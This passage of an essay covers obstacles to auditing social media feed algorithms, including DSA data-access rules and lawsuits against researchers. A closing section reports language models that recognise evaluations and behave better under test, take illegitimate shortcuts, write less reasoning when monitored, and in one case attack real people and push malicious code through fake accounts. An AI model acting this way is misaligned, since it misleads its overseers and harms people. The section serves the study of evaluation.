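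X's 2025 code release left out the real weights, but the latest update includes them. Even with the weights, a residual test would need the predictions for actual users and posts.

Researchers have also lost access to platform data. According to Efstratiou and colleagues, sock-puppet studies multiplied on YouTube mainly because its API (the interface through which outside software requests data) had functions that suited them, which YouTube no longer offers. Twitter ended free API access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024, as Boutopoulou recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026).

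The loss of such tools makes comparisons over time especially difficult. The study of Musk's account in July 2024 needed figures for several accounts before and after one date. A researcher who first hears of a suspected boost in August can't easily reconstruct July's figures, because like counts keep rising and people delete posts. A team that can afford data on only a few famous accounts will also have a poor control group.

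Boutopoulou notes that Meta has agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers. She asks who will be able to check independently whether these measures work. The bedtime reminders that kept people up later suggest that such checks are needed.

### With the platform or without it

Twitter's study of its own algorithm, run with academics, covered about 2 million users, while the independent experiment on X had 4,965. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so, other things being equal, the larger study's estimates would be about 20 times as precise.

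Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that working independently of X limited their study. Their sample was too small to test reliably which kinds of people the algorithm affected most, and they had to rely on most participants' own reports of which feed they had used. A browser extension recorded the actual setting for some volunteers, 89% of whom were on the assigned feed. But people who agree to install a research extension may be more conscientious than other participants.

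Non-compliance makes the measured effect smaller than the real one. If the algorithm changes the opinions of 6 people in 100, but 15% of each group uses the other group's feed, the measured difference is 6 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 4.2 points. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results when they corrected for the non-compliance that people reported, but this kind of correction can't account for people who misreported it.

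Working with the company solves these problems but leaves it in control of the feed, as Meta's emergency changes during the 2020 experiments showed. The company also decides which experiments take place, and it can often guess the results from its own tests. For example, if five of ten worthwhile experiments would find harm, and the company agrees to one of those and four of the other five, 20% of the published experiments would show harm instead of 50%, even though researchers conducted every one honestly.

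The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires the largest ones to undergo annual independent audits. According to *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025), these platforms must give the auditors meaningful access to their algorithms, including testing environments. With that access, an auditor could presumably run a ranker with and without a suspicious multiplier.

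Auditors may not do so. The platform pays for the audit, and the auditor's job is to check compliance with the Act, which requires platforms to deal with risks whether or not anyone intended them. Panigutti and colleagues also point out that researchers developed most existing audit methods for outsiders, so auditors with internal access have fewer designs to copy.

### Data requests under the Digital Services Act

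The Act's strictest rules apply to services whose monthly users make up at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people. Such a platform must offer at least one recommender that doesn't use profiling, as Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026). This gives outsiders a comparison feed without the company's help, as X's "Following" tab did for the American experiment. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of these services as a search engine, so the rules now apply to a chatbot too.

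Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Under Article 40(12), they ask the platform for data that is already public. Researchers report that X has rejected about three-quarters of their applications, while TikTok has approved about three-quarters. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, which most of the blocked tests need, and a national regulator decides those applications.

Researchers must meet demanding conditions to get non-public data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a keynote on these conditions by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, have no commercial interests, show that they can't get the data publicly, and meet strict standards for data protection and security. They can be based outside the EU, but they must apply separately for each platform. Their research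 must also concern systemic risks in the EU, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). A study of how X treated American voters in 2024 would probably not qualify unless it also concerned a systemic risk in the EU.

The regulator in the country where the platform is established makes the final decision. For 15 of the 25 services then on the list, that was the Irish media regulator, whose *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025) asked researchers about their plans before the procedure opened.

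The EU process for vetted researchers to request data from large tech companies opened on 28 October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had obtained access, though the process was improving (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September, Weller said that regulators still hadn't approved any applications.

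*If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes how one team was refused TikTok data. The team applied through the Dutch regulator on the day the portal opened and heard from the Irish regulator on 19 February 2026, around 80 working days later. The application had failed five of seven criteria. Among other things, the team hadn't proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers, explained enough about its independence from commercial interests, or shown that it could keep the data secure and confidential. These objections seem to be about documentation more than the research question, so a better application might succeed. But two of the team's members had already taken part in a pilot that discussed the procedure in detail, so newcomers will presumably find it harder.

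Approval wouldn't guarantee lasting access to the data. By mid-2026 the Irish regulator had not ordered any platform to release data, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*. After an order, the platform can appeal, ask for amendments or go to mediation, and researchers can lose their access later, according to a guide on the legal site Mondaq.

A successful request could still provide the predicted engagement and logged probabilities that would make the residual test and reweighting possible. Researchers also asked for data on the companies' own randomized experiments, known as A/B tests, which could show what staff knew. But applicants have to request data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of what they hold, but Weller called these underdeveloped and highly superficial. Article 40 also gives researchers access only to data,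 so it doesn't let them retrain a recommender or run an experiment on its users.

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. It first used this power in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that the Commission's objections included the cost of access, X's demands about researchers' affiliations and its refusal of applicants outside the EU. That part of the decision concerned public data, so it doesn't directly help anyone who needs the ranker's predictions.

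### Lawsuits and closed accounts

Researchers who collect data without permission can lose their accounts or be taken to court. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University whose browser extension let volunteers share the political ads they saw. Facebook cited its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, but an official at the commission replied that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. That summer the German organization AlgorithmWatch ended a study of how Instagram ranks posts, after what it described as a threat from Facebook. Facebook disputed that description.

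In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported on hate speech on the platform. The suit was partly about how the group had obtained its data. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed.

A lawsuit can discourage research even if the platform loses, because a small team may not be able to afford a defence. Researchers may avoid studies that could get them sued, so a shortage of findings against a company is weak evidence that there is nothing to find, especially if the company is likely to sue.

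### Privacy and spam

Platforms have reasons for secrecy even when they have nothing to hide. When the EU was working out the rules for Article 40, they argued that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly. According to Bruns, Weller responds that the same platforms regularly sell these data.

This reply exposes an inconsistency, but the privacy risk is real. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, an academic's app collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and the data ended up with a political consultancy. The strength of the privacy argument depends on what the platform is withholding. The points a ranker gives for a like or a reply reveal nothing about any user. A log of everything someone watched or skipped might reveal their religion or an illness, even without their name. A researcher could study such logs by sending the analysis to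 the company's computers and receiving only totals, but would have to trust the company to run it on complete data.

The other common argument is that spammers would exploit a published formula. This is plausible, since writers already adapt to whatever a feed rewards, but platforms could still show the details in confidence to vetted researchers. X has published weights, so at least one large platform seems to find the risk acceptable. Secrecy may also favor professional spammers, who have the resources to work out the formula by trial and error when ordinary users and most researchers don't.

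### Findings with a date

If a company changes its ranking partway through a study without announcing it, the study's average can be misleading. For example, a feed might favour one party by 8 points for the first three weeks of a seven-week audit, then by only 1 point for the last four weeks because the company changed the ranking. The audit would report an average skew of (3 × 8 + 4 × 1)/7 = 4 points, although the skew was not 4 points in any week.

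Unannounced changes also make failed replications hard to interpret. If a second team finds no skew a year later, the first team may have been wrong, or the company may have fixed the problem. Only the company knows which, unless someone else kept records of the feed in between.

Even a short gap between when feeds are collected and when the code is published can matter. Efstratiou and colleagues studied feeds from February 2023, about a month before Twitter published its code. They consider it highly likely that the same version of the algorithm, or a very similar one, produced those feeds. If so, they could compare what the code was built to do with what it did. Their assumption is reasonable for the main parts of the ranker, but engineers could have removed any temporary boost to Musk's tweets before the code was published.

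Delays in European data access harm research on some questions more than others. If a platform kept its logs, researchers can still find out years later what a ranker did during an election. But they can't go back and survey its users at the time, or randomize who saw which feed.

Running the same audit continuously would partly solve this problem. The records would show the date of any sudden change in the feed, and an unannounced change on a day without major news can be easier to interpret than the jump of 13 July 2024, because there is no other event that might explain it.

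### Models that recognize a test

Language models present a different problem because they can recognize that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

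A model may consider that it is being tested without acting any differently. Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring whether its behavior changes. An investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the result. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the scores indicated that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

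A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting illegitimate shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a sentence in the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls the work very tentative. The added sentence may also have hinted at what the testers wanted, so recognizing a test may not account for the whole drop.

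If models can recognize a test, a pass loses more of its value as evidence than a fail does. Suppose one in five models would manipulate users in ordinary use. Suppose also that these models pass a test for manipulation 30% of the time if they can't recognize it and 90% of the time if they can, while models that don't manipulate always pass. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is manipulative from 20% to 7% if manipulative models can't recognize the test, but only to 18% if they can.

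A failed test is informative even when the model seems to think the situation is artificial. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the evaluation, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

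XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or awareness of being evaluated. Like the four explanations for a skewed feed, these two can produce the same record. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how the models behave when they don't suspect a test.

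Tests of intent are especially vulnerable to the model recognizing that it is being tested. In the guarantee test, the sentence that guarantees the outcome can sound as if a tester wrote it. If the model then stops manipulating the user, it may have stopped because manipulation no longer serves a purpose or because it recognized the test. One control is an equally odd statement that guarantees something irrelevant. If the manipulation continues after that statement but stops after the relevant guarantee, suspicion is a less likely explanation. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity could also check whether signs of suspicion are equally common in both conditions.

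Written reasoning may change under observation too. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. Ordinary conversations from before anyone planned a test would be better evidence of how a model usually behaves, but the company holds those records, and they are private to its users.
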